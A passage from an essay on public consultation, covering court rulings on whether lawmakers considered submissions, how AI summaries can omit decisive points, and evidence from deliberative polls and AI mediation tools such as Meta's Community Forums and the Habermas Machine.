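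The bill then went to the NCOP. Provincial legislatures held 60 more hearings between July and October 2023, according to the Parliament of South Africa, and the health minister told the NCOP's health committee that organisations had mostly raised the same issues as before. Parliamentary Monitoring Group's *National Health Insurance (NHI) Bill* records that the health department summarised the provincial submissions for the committee. So the department sponsoring the bill also told lawmakers what the public thought of it, as Treasury had done with procurement.

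### Six judges against five

The court ruled on two challenges to the NHI Act on 27 November 2026. The Board of Healthcare Funders, which represents 65 private medical schemes and administrators, argued that nobody could comment meaningfully without knowing what the scheme would cost or which services it would cover. All the judges rejected this argument (Hawker-Kalubi, 2026, *CounCourt dismisses NHI challenges but fight over universal healthcare plan not over*). They held that people need enough information to take part, but not "perfect information", and that Parliament could not yet provide reliable costs for a scheme that will take decades to introduce. The evidence also did not show that Parliament had a closed mind.

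The judges split on the second challenge. Alan Winde, the premier of the Western Cape, challenged the NCOP's part of the process and wanted Parliament to redo it (Hawker-Kalubi, 2026, *‘Redo NHI process’, says Western Cape Premier Winde as ConCourt ponders challenges*). He lost by six votes to five. Justice Steven Majiedt, who wrote for the minority, read out the summary of both sides' reasoning.

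*NHI Survives First Two Constitutional Challenges* (Broughton, 2026) gives the minority's findings from that summary. Most provinces had supported the bill on condition that Parliament accepted their proposals and amendments, but the NCOP committee "mechanically treated these mandates as votes in favour of the bill". The Western Cape's 635-page report got a separate 35-minute meeting, too late to affect the deliberations. The report from Gauteng, the most populous province, never arrived, without explanation, and the NCOP did nothing to obtain it. The minority thought this was unreasonable for a law that would affect almost everyone's healthcare.

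The majority, led by Justice Jody Kollapen, looked at the process as a whole. Jacaranda FM's *Justices question procedural flaws argument in ConCourt NHI hearing* reports that he had asked at the hearing whether the court should do this or concentrate on particular failures. The majority examined the committee's meetings in detail and concluded that members had a "common understanding" of the concerns and had considered them. Gauteng's residents had reached the committee by other routes, through written submissions and committee members who attended the provincial hearings. In the majority's view, the lack of amendments showed at most that the arguments had not persuaded the committee, and reasonable participation "does not guarantee that the outcome will change".

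For the majority, it was enough that lawmakers knew the public's concerns. The minority also wanted lawmakers to deal with the conditions that provinces attached to their support, which a summary can easily omit. If a province writes, "We support the bill if it guarantees funding for rural clinics," and an official records this as support, the record leaves out the only part that could have changed the bill. Consult's agree-or-disagree labels could omit the condition in the same way unless a later theme includes it.

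The majority's weakest point is that opinions on the bill were so sharply divided that persuasion was unlikely. Such division helps explain why an honest process might change nothing. But it could also excuse lawmakers who had made up their minds, and the excuse would work better the more controversial the law.

### Whether closer review would paralyse lawmaking

The majority also thought it inappropriate to audit a legislature's public participation in a formulaic or forensic way. If courts did that, it reasoned, nearly every such challenge would "collapse into a substantive review of the legislation itself". This concern is serious because, among 339,000 submissions, the losing side will always find an argument that nobody answered properly. To decide whether the answer was good enough, judges would have to assess the argument itself, and they would end up making health policy. Legislatures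 might respond by consulting as little as the law allowed, or by spending years on defensive paperwork. American lawyers have long complained of a similar problem in federal agencies, which they call ossification, though they disagree about how severe it is.

But the minority's main complaints did not require an audit of that kind. A judge can find out whether Gauteng's report reached the committee without having any view on health insurance. The unanimous procurement judgment took the same approach. The judges established that Treasury had not answered most submissions, and that no one could show that lawmakers had seen the points by another route. They did this without judging the quality of the answers Treasury did give.

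Courts have other ways to limit the damage. They can suspend an order, as in *Mogale*, so that the law stays in force while Parliament fixes the process. They can ask for more public participation when a law matters more, and reject challenges from people who never tried to take part. Software can now do much of the sorting, so the number of submissions is a weaker excuse for leaving people out.

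The majority has a better case when challengers say that lawmakers received a point but gave it too little thought. Process is hard to separate from policy in those cases, so some restraint by judges seems sensible.

In *Procedurally correct, politically closed*, Rutledge (2026), who runs an organisation for communities affected by mining, warns of the opposite danger, that the court may protect democracy's institutions while failing to safeguard its content. He argues that a state can keep its legal authority long after it has begun to lose its political legitimacy. This is a fair warning about how much a favourable ruling proves. The six judges found that the NCOP's process was lawful, which is a lower standard than giving people good reason to accept the result.

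### Relying on summaries in other countries

South Africa is unusual in applying such a duty to its legislature. The US Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the Constitution gives the public no general right to a hearing from policymakers. But American agencies and British ministers do have such duties when they make rules under powers a legislature has given them. Some of the cases on these duties deal directly with how much a decision-maker may leave to staff.

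The best-known American decisions on this point are the four *Morgan* cases, about an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that set maximum charges for livestock traders in Kansas City. The traders complained that the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence. In 1936 the Supreme Court wrote that "the one who decides must hear", but immediately added that competent subordinates may take, sift and analyse the evidence, provided that the person who decides then considers and appraises it.

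When the dispute returned to the Court in 1938, the Secretary had read only parts of a record of more than 10,000 pages to get a general sense of it, though he had also read the traders' brief and talked to his staff. The Court did not object to this, but it overturned the order because the traders had never had a proper chance to answer the government's case. In 1941 it went further, saying that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary about how he studied the record and that courts would not normally probe a decision-maker's mind. The *Morgan* cases concerned a formal hearing, which resembles a trial, so they apply only by analogy to a comment period.

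When American courts review a comment period, they look mainly at what the agency wrote down. An agency must consider and respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Significant comments are, roughly, those that raise a relevant point which, if true, would require a change to the proposed rule, as an appeals court explained in *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977). The agency can ignore speculation and need not answer every comment.

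In American law, failing to answer a single significant comment can be enough for a court to reject an agency's rule. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), the Food and Drug Administration had ordered producers to heat smoked fish to temperatures that would prevent botulism. Commenters warned that the treatment would make some kinds of fish unsellable, and the agency did not answer them. An appeals court refused to enforce the rule against a producer of smoked whitefish. South Africa's court spoke of a significant number of submissions, whereas American courts ask whether a particular submission is significant, so a lone expert's comment may count under the American standard but not the South African one.

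English law pays more attention to what reaches the person who decides. Its basic rules come from *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), a dispute over school closures:

- the authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage
- it must give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently
- it must allow adequate time
- it must conscientiously take the responses into account.

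The UK Supreme Court endorsed these principles in *R (Moseley) v Haringey* (2014). Haringey, a London borough, had consulted residents on cutting help with local tax for poorer households and had implied that there was no alternative. The court held the consultation unlawful because the council had not mentioned options such as raising the tax or using its reserves. The mothers in Arnstein's playground surveys had similarly answered without knowing their options.

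Stephen Sedley, the barrister who had proposed the *Gunning* principles, later dealt with summaries as a judge in *R (National Association of Health Stores) v Secretary of State for Health* (2005). The government had banned kava-kava, a herbal remedy, over fears of liver damage. Trade bodies complained that officials had not given the minister relevant information about expert opinion. The Court of Appeal held that a minister does not automatically know what officials know, so if the law requires the minister to consider something, someone has to put it before the minister. But officials may leave out less important material, and the court found that nothing they had omitted was important enough to overturn the ban.

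That judgment drew on an Australian case with a different outcome. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a minister decided to grant land to an Aboriginal land trust. A mining company had written to the government to correct a mistaken impression about a uranium deposit on the land, but the department's briefing left out the correction. Australia's High Court held that the minister could rely on a summary instead of reading all the papers. But the decision was invalid because this summary omitted a material fact that the minister was bound to consider. It did not matter that the minister had acted in good faith and did not know about the omission.

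### A test for machine summaries

People wrote all the summaries in these cases, so applying the cases to AI requires inference. The *Morgan* Court allowed "competent subordinates" to sift evidence, and lawyers could argue about whether software qualifies. That may not matter much, because the courts in the procurement cases and *Peko-Wallsend* cared about what failed to reach the decider, and an omission does the same harm whether an official or a language model made it.

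Together, the cases require four things, though no single judgment sets them all out. The input must arrive in time to affect the actual proposal, its substance must reach the decision-maker, the decision-maker must be open to persuasion, and a record must show all this. These are duties of public bodies, and whether anything similar binds an AI company is a separate question. The two South African rulings from 2026 compare as follows.

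| Condition | Procurement, unanimous | NHI, majority of six | NHI, minority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| In time | No: four hours to read the new chapter | Yes: residents had a reasonable opportunity | No: the Western Cape's report came too late |
| Substance reached the decider | No: summaries left out most comments | Yes: members understood the concerns | No: Gauteng's report never arrived |
| Open to persuasion | Impossible for comments that lawmakers never saw | Yes: unpersuaded, but willing to consider | Doubtful: the committee counted conditional support as votes |
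| Record | No sign of reading or treatment by theme | The committee's meetings were enough | No explanation for the missing report |

Suppose a health regulator proposes a rule that medical chatbots must give the maximum daily dose printed on the packet whenever a user asks how much of a medicine to take. The regulator receives 10,000 comments. A language model sorts them into 14 themes and writes a summary that covers every theme, with an accurate count of the comments in each.

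One theme is "accuracy of medical information", with 1,900 comments. One of these is a letter from a hospital pharmacist. She writes that some common medicines leave the body through the kidneys, so the maximum dose on the packet can poison a patient with kidney disease. Under the proposed rule, a chatbot would have to quote that dose even to a user who had just mentioned the disease. The summary reports only that many contributors "stressed the importance of accurate information". The regulator's board reads the summary and adopts the rule unchanged.

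The summary fails the second condition because the board learned from it that people care about accuracy, but not that the rule could poison someone. It is still excellent by the usual measures, since the model gave the pharmacist's letter the right label and her comment would score a perfect F1. Meeting the third condition cannot help, because even an open-minded board could not be persuaded by an argument it never saw. The record shows that software processed the letter, but not that anyone considered it.

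American courts would probably set the rule aside if the regulator did not publish an answer to her comment, which is significant under *Home Box Office* because the rule would have to change if she is right. Australian courts would probably treat the omission as they did in *Peko-Wallsend* if the law required the regulator to consider patient safety. An English court could reach the same result, because a risk of poisoning is hard to dismiss as unimportant.

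In South Africa the outcome is harder to predict. The NHI majority might accept that the board understood the general concern about accuracy, especially if it had learned about kidney disease from its own medical advisers. The minority's approach and much of the reasoning in the procurement case would favour the pharmacist. But the procurement court required proper consideration of a significant number of submissions, and the regulator could reply that it had considered 9,999 of them.

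If the model had instead dropped one of 900 letters saying "I don't trust chatbots", a court would probably not object. Whether an omission matters legally depends on whether the missing point could have changed the decision, and neither F1 nor a count of the themes covered measures that.

The regulator could instruct the model to apply the American definition of a significant comment. The model would also flag each submission that, if true, would require a change to the rule. Officials would read every flagged comment, and the board would receive those objections in full alongside the summary. The model would miss some, so officials would need to audit a sample of the comments it had not flagged.

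Asking the model to draft the regulator's replies as well would be riskier. A written reply has been useful evidence in court partly because someone had to understand the comment to answer it. If software can produce 10,000 plausible replies overnight, a reply is no longer evidence that anyone understood the comment. The regulator would need better evidence, such as minutes in which the board discusses the pharmacist's objection and explains why it kept or changed the rule.

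## The deliberative view that a representative sample should weigh the issues first

The hospital pharmacist could help the regulator only because she chose to write. Even a perfect reading of 10,000 comments shows only what 10,000 volunteers think, and many of them have never heard the other side's best argument. Deliberative democrats think collective decisions get their authority from people reasoning about them together, so they want to choose the participants and inform them before asking for their opinions. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, invented the deliberative poll to do this.

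### What the public would think

Ordinary polls deal with self-selection by choosing a sample, but Fishkin objects that they often measure opinions that barely exist. One person among millions has little reason to study an issue, since her view will almost never decide anything, but she may answer the pollster anyway. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about a fictitious law, the Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third offered an opinion. People who do follow an issue tend to rely on sources they already agree with.

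Fishkin wants to know what people would think about an issue if they could consider it under good conditions. Nobody can brief a whole country, so he briefs a sample and uses its final opinion as an estimate of what everyone else would conclude.

If the chatbot company wanted to settle its medical rule this way, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. A polling firm surveys a random sample of the public on several possible rules.
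2. The firm invites most of the sample to the event and keeps the rest as a control group, who only answer surveys.
3. Organisers write a briefing with arguments for and against each rule, and an advisory committee with varied views checks it for balance.
4. Participants discuss the rules in small groups. A moderator keeps order without offering opinions, and each group agrees on questions for the experts.
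5. Experts who disagree with one another, perhaps a doctor and a patients' advocate, answer the questions in front of everyone.
6. Participants and the control group take the survey again.

Participants answer the last survey individually and never have to agree on a recommendation, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group. The control group shows how much opinion would have moved without the event. Suppose participants' average support for a cautious rule rises from 5.0 to 6.5 on a ten-point scale, while the control group's rises from 5.0 to 5.6 because newspapers reported a poisoning that week. The event then accounts for 0.9 points of the change:

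(6.5 − 5.0) − (5.6 − 5.0) = 0.9

### America in One Room

The best-known deliberative poll brought 523 registered voters from around the United States to Dallas in 2019, according to Ms. Magazine's *A Year-Long Experiment Attempted to See if Americans Can Agree on Politics* (2020). Over a long weekend they discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group answered the same questions at home.

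Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, found that discussion brought Democrats and Republicans much closer on policy and greatly reduced their dislike of each other. Before the event, 26 of the 49 proposals met the organisers' definition of extremely polarised, meaning that most Democrats and most Republicans stood on opposite sides and at least 15% of each party chose the most extreme answer. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to go home before applying for legal residence fell from about 80% to about 40%. Democratic support also fell for some expensive proposals, such as a government bond for every newborn.

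This is good evidence for Fishkin's central point. An agency that had collected comments from the same people a week earlier would have got quite different answers. But the weekend combined a briefing, expert panels and several days with political opponents, so the experiment cannot show which of these changed people's minds. An online event about chatbots may not have the same effect.

### What happened when AI companies tried it

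Meta has run deliberative polls with Fishkin's lab since 2022 under the name Community Forums. Meta chooses the topics, looking for important questions that involve difficult trade-offs and affect more than one product.

| Forum | Participants | Subject | Changes Meta has named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaverse, 2022 | Over 6,000 in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual worlds | "Mute assist", a speech-detection tool |
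| Generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Principles for chatbots | User notifications, approach to chatbot memory, neutral default |
| Generative AI, 2024 | 887 in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa | Personalised AI agents | None |
| Multi-company forum, 2025 | 503 in India and the US | Uses of AI agents | None |
| AI wearables, 2025 | 319 in the US | AI glasses | None |

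The 2023 forum has the most detailed results. Participants in each country spent a weekend considering 38 proposals, on questions including whether chatbots should seem human and whether people should be free to use them for romance. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compared the participants with 1,108 people in control groups.

Opinions changed most clearly on privacy. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, participants turned against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. They much preferred a version in which users know about it and can see and delete their chat history. By the end, that version had between 78% and 88% support in the four countries.

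Most opinions changed little. Chang and colleagues compared participants with a control group on 36 items in each of four countries. In 30 of the 144 comparisons, participants' opinions changed significantly more or less than the control group's. Chance alone would produce about seven such differences. Only four of the 30 were in the United States. Chang and colleagues argue that an unchanged opinion also matters once people have heard the arguments against it. That is reasonable, but with so few changes, an ordinary survey would have given Meta many of the same answers for much less money.

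Meta's own summary was less careful, and it shows that results can be blurred without a language model. Broxmeyer (2024) wrote for the company in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that most participants thought chatbots should be able to use past conversations if people are informed, and that agreement "rose as a result of the deliberations". Agreement fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. It rose in Spain and the United States, but Americans' average rating rose no more than their control group's, so only the Spanish increase looks like an effect of the forum.

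Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* cites an "overwhelming consensus" for using past conversations as long as users know. It mentions a preference for user controls but not the option to delete the history, even though that option made the proposal more popular in every country. In the South African health insurance case, the minority similarly objected that a committee had recorded conditional support as unconditional.

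Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the multi-company forum in November 2025. It asked participants about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to riskier uses if, for example, the user had to approve the final action. They also favoured agents that adapt to a user's culture. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they preferred that agents ask users about their culture rather than infer it from location or language.

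Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, responded that the results underscored the importance of the company's "key focus areas" of security, privacy and safeguards. A company could say this without changing anything. Meta promised more when it started the programme. *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) said that Meta would publish a response to the metaverse results and explain any actions it would take. After complaints about the programme, Meta promised further disclosure, and the Stanford lab arranged calls to tell past participants what had happened to their input (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*).

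In the wearables forum, participants' opposition to the most ambitious product, glasses that always process their surroundings and automatically select what to record, rose from 55% to 73% (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Their support for recording only on the wearer's instruction rose from 73% to 86%. The lab compared participants with the control group only on their opinions before the event, so the size of the forum's own effect is uncertain.

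### Software in the moderator's chair

Meta's metaverse forum had far more participants than the few hundred who usually attend a deliberative poll. Split into groups of ten, 6,000 people would need about 600 moderators. The Stanford lab uses software instead. Its online platform manages the queue of speakers on a video call, prompts quiet people to talk, intervenes when someone is abusive and moves the group through the arguments on each proposal. It also helps the group write its questions for the experts. Unlike Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, it does not draft a statement of what the group thinks.

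More than 90% of participants in the wearables forum agreed that the platform gave everyone an opportunity to take part. But 20% agreed that it "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions". They may have meant only that it kept pushing them to consider the other side, as it is meant to do. Nobody can tell whether 20% is high without a similar figure for human moderators, but the organisers should find out what those participants noticed.

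Before that forum, 56.5% of participants also used a chatbot that answered questions from the briefing materials and declined questions that went beyond them. This restriction makes the chatbot less likely to invent facts, but it also means participants can't get arguments from it that the briefing left out.

Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI should make information easier to get without hurrying the discussion, because people need time to understand opposing views. They would let models summarise, translate and moderate, but not reach conclusions for participants. A small study in Kirklees, in the north of England, suggests that even a tool that only supplies information can affect what a group talks about.

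Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby (2026), in *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action*, compared two meetings about local climate policy, held a week apart. Fourteen people met without AI, and another 15 could question a chatbot supplied with scientific reports and national, regional and council policies. Human facilitators sat at every table, typed in the questions and read out the answers. Two council climate officers and a university researcher then scored the groups' 42 proposals without knowing which group had produced them. On average, proposals from the group with the chatbot scored about 37% higher, and few of them scored very low.

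The chatbot also slowed people down, and the group using it produced 18 proposals, compared with the other group's 24. Some members of the chatbot group rated their knowledge of climate change lower afterwards, and the facilitators worried that people might trust their own experience less. When someone asked how climate change affected Ravensthorpe, where the meeting took place, the chatbot described it as both a suburb and a rural area in the same answer, and participants went on to discuss crops.

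A study with 29 participants can show that a community group can use such a tool, and it can reveal problems like these, but it cannot establish that the chatbot caused the 37% difference, because it compared only one meeting with another. Some of the gap could have come from a more talkative table, or from practice, since the facilitators had already run the whole session once without the chatbot. The 42 proposals came from only six tables, so they are not 42 independent pieces of evidence. The council's officers might also have favoured ideas that resembled the council's own policies, although the university researcher saw an even larger difference than they did.

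The participants were also not a representative sample. A community centre recruited them to reach people whom climate debates usually miss, and 26 of the 29 were women, most of them of Pakistani background. That was a good reason to recruit them, but the result is weak evidence of how the tool would work in a deliberative poll. Producing better-written proposals is also a different goal from Fishkin's, which is to find out what an informed public wants.

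### Who stays away, and who writes the briefing

Random selection does not remove self-selection, because people can decline. For the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels, which people choose to join. Of these, 5,476 were interested in attending. YouGov invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 took part, about 9% of those interviewed.

Chang and colleagues say that the results nevertheless apply to each country's general population, because they weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education. This weighting cannot correct for interest in the subject, and there are signs that interest mattered. Before the event, about 60% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while the Pew Research Center found that summer that only about 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The gap is large, although the questions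 were not identical.

The control group cannot reveal this problem, because its members had also said they wanted to attend. Even so, the Germans who turned up differed significantly from that group on 13 of 36 items before the discussion started, and were notably more hostile to chatbot romance and to the use of people's online activity. Chang and colleagues offer some reassurance, because chatbot users and non-users mostly held similar views and moved closer together during the event. Meta also helps participants with internet access and childcare. The sample is much better than 10,000 volunteers, but it is still some way from a cross-section of the public.

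The briefing can bias the result too. The people who vetted it for the multi-company forum included the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, and academics from Indian universities. Some of them also sat on the expert panels, so the panels would probably not have corrected any blind spot the vetters shared.

Vetting the arguments also does not help much if the sponsor has chosen a slanted question. The 2024 forum asked "How should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences to users?", which presupposes that they should. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* then reports public support for the company's vision of personalised AI. In the wearables forum, all three proposals about recording were written from the wearer's point of view ("I should control when AI is processing my environment"). Participants themselves raised the rights of bystanders, but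 they had no proposal to vote for that would give bystanders a veto.

Good materials also don't guarantee that people learn what matters. The share of wearables participants who could describe "frontier AI" correctly rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use only went from 12% to 13%. These participants had thought harder about AI glasses than most Americans, but Fishkin's "good conditions" presumably include knowing something about how the product works.

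In every country at all three of Meta's AI forums, more participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives after the event than before. Familiarity may explain this, since many people at the 2023 forum tried a chatbot for the first time. The pattern still deserves some suspicion, because a company selling AI would hope for it. But participants also voted against always-on glasses and undisclosed use of conversations, which suggests that the forums were more than advertising.

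### Whether the changes last

A year after America in One Room, participants still differed from the control group in how they voted. Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* describes large effects on turnout and voting, particularly among people who had begun to follow politics more closely. Changes in policy opinions seem to have been less durable. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) presents the moderation of political attitudes only as a short-run effect and includes a discussion question about why people "ultimately went back to their old views".

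Fishkin can accept this without giving up his theory. He claims to know what people think under good conditions, and participants who go home to their usual news sources are no longer under those conditions. But it weakens the practical case for relying on the result. If participants no longer hold the view a year later, it is harder to tell everyone else to accept it on the grounds that they would have agreed after deliberating.

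For AI, the facts also change quickly. Meta says it can keep returning to the 2023 results because they concern basic values. After discussion in 2023, 54% of American participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. In the 2025 wearables forum, the figure after discussion was 47%. The samples and topics differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests Meta should ask again from time to time.

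### Why everyone else should accept the result

Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher at Northwestern University, argues that people outside the sample would lack good reason to let it decide for them, even if the sample were perfect, the briefing balanced and the changes in opinion permanent. She made this objection in a 2015 article and developed it in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020).

Defenders of these forums often say that the participants can speak for the public because they are like the public. Lafont replies that they are like the public only when they arrive. A forum is meant to change uninformed opinions, so if it works, the participants leave with views that the public does not share.

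A user who wants plain medical answers from the chatbot may learn that half the participants who shared her view dropped it after the briefing. She cannot tell whether she would have dropped it too, and she has not heard the arguments that persuaded them. If the company simply adopts the result, she has to defer to strangers she did not choose and cannot remove. Lafont calls this blind deference and thinks it is incompatible with self-government. Self-government requires that citizens be able to endorse the laws they live under after thinking about them, and improving the opinions of 500 people does not help the millions of others who must obey to do that.

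Lafont would keep such forums and use them to start public debate, for example by showing that informed citizens reject an existing policy. Campaigners could then use the sample's arguments to try to persuade the rest of the public.

Fishkin responds that a deliberative poll has "recommending force". It gives officials and voters a reason to take a conclusion seriously, but they still make the decision. Mongolia passed a law in 2017 requiring a deliberative poll before parliament amends the constitution, but parliament's elected members still vote on the amendments. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have also proposed a national holiday, Deliberation Day, on which all voters could discuss an election in small groups. This would narrow the gap between the sample and the public that Lafont objects to, but it would cost a lot.

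Other defenders argue that citizens can defer to these forums without doing so blindly. Mark Warren and John Gastil compare the forums to other sources that busy citizens reasonably trust, and think the forums may deserve more trust than parties or interest groups because their members have no stake in winning. In Oregon, a panel of about two dozen voters studies a ballot measure and writes a page of findings and arguments for and against it. The state prints the page in the pamphlet it sends to voters, who can read the reasons and still vote the other way.

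This seems to answer Lafont when the forum only advises and the public can see its reasons, but it does not answer her when a decision-maker adopts the sample's numbers as the will of the people. Fishkin's reply also relies on someone accountable making the final decision. That condition could hold for Colorado's AI law, the subject of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's 2025 poll, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, because voters can remove the legislators who write such laws. Meta's users, by contrast, cannot vote out its product managers, who can follow the recommendations they like and ignore the rest.

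Following Oregon's example, the chatbot company could publish the arguments that changed participants' minds along with the final percentages, including whatever participants said about people who have no doctor to see. It could then ask the original 10,000 commenters to respond before it sets the rule, so that the woman who wanted plain answers could dispute those arguments.

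## The view that machines may draft if people judge the draft

If the chatbot company sent its draft rule back to the 10,000 commenters, they could correct it before anyone acted on it. The British government and OpenAI did not give their contributors that chance. Some researchers think this check matters more than who writes the draft. In their view, a language model may write a statement on a group's behalf, because the statement has no standing until the people it speaks for have had a chance to rate, amend or reject it.

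People already let lawyers draft for them in a similar way. A lawyer's letter represents the client's position because the client approved it, even if the client could never have written it. But the approval counts only if the client read the letter, noticed anything important it left out, and was free to refuse.

How well a group can judge a draft depends on the method. Research on online deliberation has produced many ideals, such as including everyone, but Grossi (2026) points out in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that hardly anyone has asked which algorithms would achieve them. Three methods are developed enough to examine in detail. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes a single statement for a group, Polis looks for statements that win support from people who usually disagree, and generative social choice produces a short list of statements that each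 represent part of the public.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named their system after him. The system works like a mediator who meets each side privately and then proposes something everyone might accept, so the participants never talk to one another.

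Suppose five of the chatbot's users try to agree on the medical rule. Each spends five minutes writing a paragraph with a position and reasons. The process then runs as follows:

1. A language model reads the five paragraphs and writes 16 candidate statements.
2. Another model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each of the five people would rank the candidates.
3. Software treats these predictions as ballots and picks a winner by the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting.
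4. The system repeats these steps to produce several winners, which the five people rate and rank themselves.
5. Each person privately criticises the group's top choice, and the system uses the critiques to write and select revised statements.
6. The five people rank the revised statements, then choose between the best of these and the best initial statement.

The Schulze method compares candidates two at a time. Take three of the 16: P promises a plain answer, Q adds advice to see a doctor, and R adds a list of places to get care, including free clinics. The model predicts these rankings:

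- two people: Q, R, P
- one person: R, Q, P
- one person: R, P, Q
- one person: P, R, Q.

Q and R tie with two first choices each. But three of the five people prefer R to Q and four prefer R to P, so R wins. Sometimes no candidate beats all the others, as when P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P. The method then compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its weakest victory. It also stops near-copies from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all 16 drafts.

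Much of the voting in this system is therefore simulated, and people see only the drafts that survived it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, say that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements people endorsed. They acknowledge that the predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain themselves. The model might then cast those people's simulated votes wrongly. One remedy the researchers suggest is to let participants see and correct the predictions.

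### What the experiments found

In total, 5,734 UK residents discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. Mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that their group liked best.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time, and they agreed with the machine's statements more strongly. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), and people tended to favour longer statements, but the machine's advantage in agreement remained after the researchers controlled for length.

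The system outperformed the human mediators by a modest margin. The mediators were ordinary participants, so the result does not show how the system would compare with a professional. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on the system's speed, since it took seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The article's opening summary still lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages. The closest result in the main text is that judges were less likely to think the machine's statements expressed the writer's own opinion, which is a narrower kind of fairness.

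In three further experiments with 1,692 people, participants chose the statement revised using their critiques over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it simply because they had worked on it, so the researchers tested this with 245 new participants. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the statements they then ranked came from a version of the system that had not received the critiques. People ranked the statements that used their critiques above those that didn't. This is probably the best evidence for letting people amend a draft, because their objections improved the text by their own standards.

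The researchers also asked whether groups became less divided. Before and after the discussion, participants rated a fixed position such as "Taxes are too high". The measure of agreement is the gap between the two sides, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points:

80 − 20 = 60

Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one experiment the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions, so seeing other views was not enough to raise it. An exploratory analysis found a similar effect in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the increase may come from having any mediator, human or machine, write a good compromise.

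Tessler and colleagues then repeated the exercise with 200 people who resembled the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, income and region. Endorsement was about as high as before, and agreement rose again. All the groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. Opinion moved in a consistent direction across groups on five of the questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while opinion on Brexit did not move.

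These participants received no briefing and heard no experts, so the exercise lacked much of what Fishkin means by good conditions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine does not inform anyone and that organisers would need separate tools to do so. If all five users wrongly believe that the maximum dose on a packet is safe for everyone, the machine could write them an excellent statement that repeats the error.

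### What happened to minority views

A system that maximises approval could simply write for the majority. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used software that converts text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they drew a line between a clear "agree" and a clear "disagree" and measured where every opinion and group statement fell on it. They used these positions to estimate how much weight the minority's opinions had in the group statement.

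In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, probably because minority members criticized the first draft and the system revised it in response. The groups as a whole liked the revisions, so the added weight does not seem to have hurt the majority.

The result is encouraging, especially because Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that language models' summaries often under-represent minority views. However, people's own opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority side growing in 29–32% of rounds and the minority side in 20–26%.

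But a text's position on the line shows only which side it takes and how strongly, not why. A user who wants a plain answer because she has no doctor is on the same side as many users who have a doctor, so a statement could drop her reason entirely without moving along the line. The weight of 0.36 is therefore good evidence that minority positions affected the text, but weak evidence that minority arguments did.

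### Polis and agreement across groups

The Habermas Machine experiments used groups of about five people. Polis collects votes from hundreds or thousands of people on statements that participants usually write themselves. Its mathematics works the same way whoever writes the statements, so an organiser could put machine-written drafts to the same vote. Anthropic used Polis to gather public principles for its Collective Constitutional AI experiment.

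The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Nobody votes on everything, so the software fills each gap with that statement's average vote. It then uses principal component analysis to reduce the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike appear close together, and divides the map into opinion groups with k-means, a standard clustering method.

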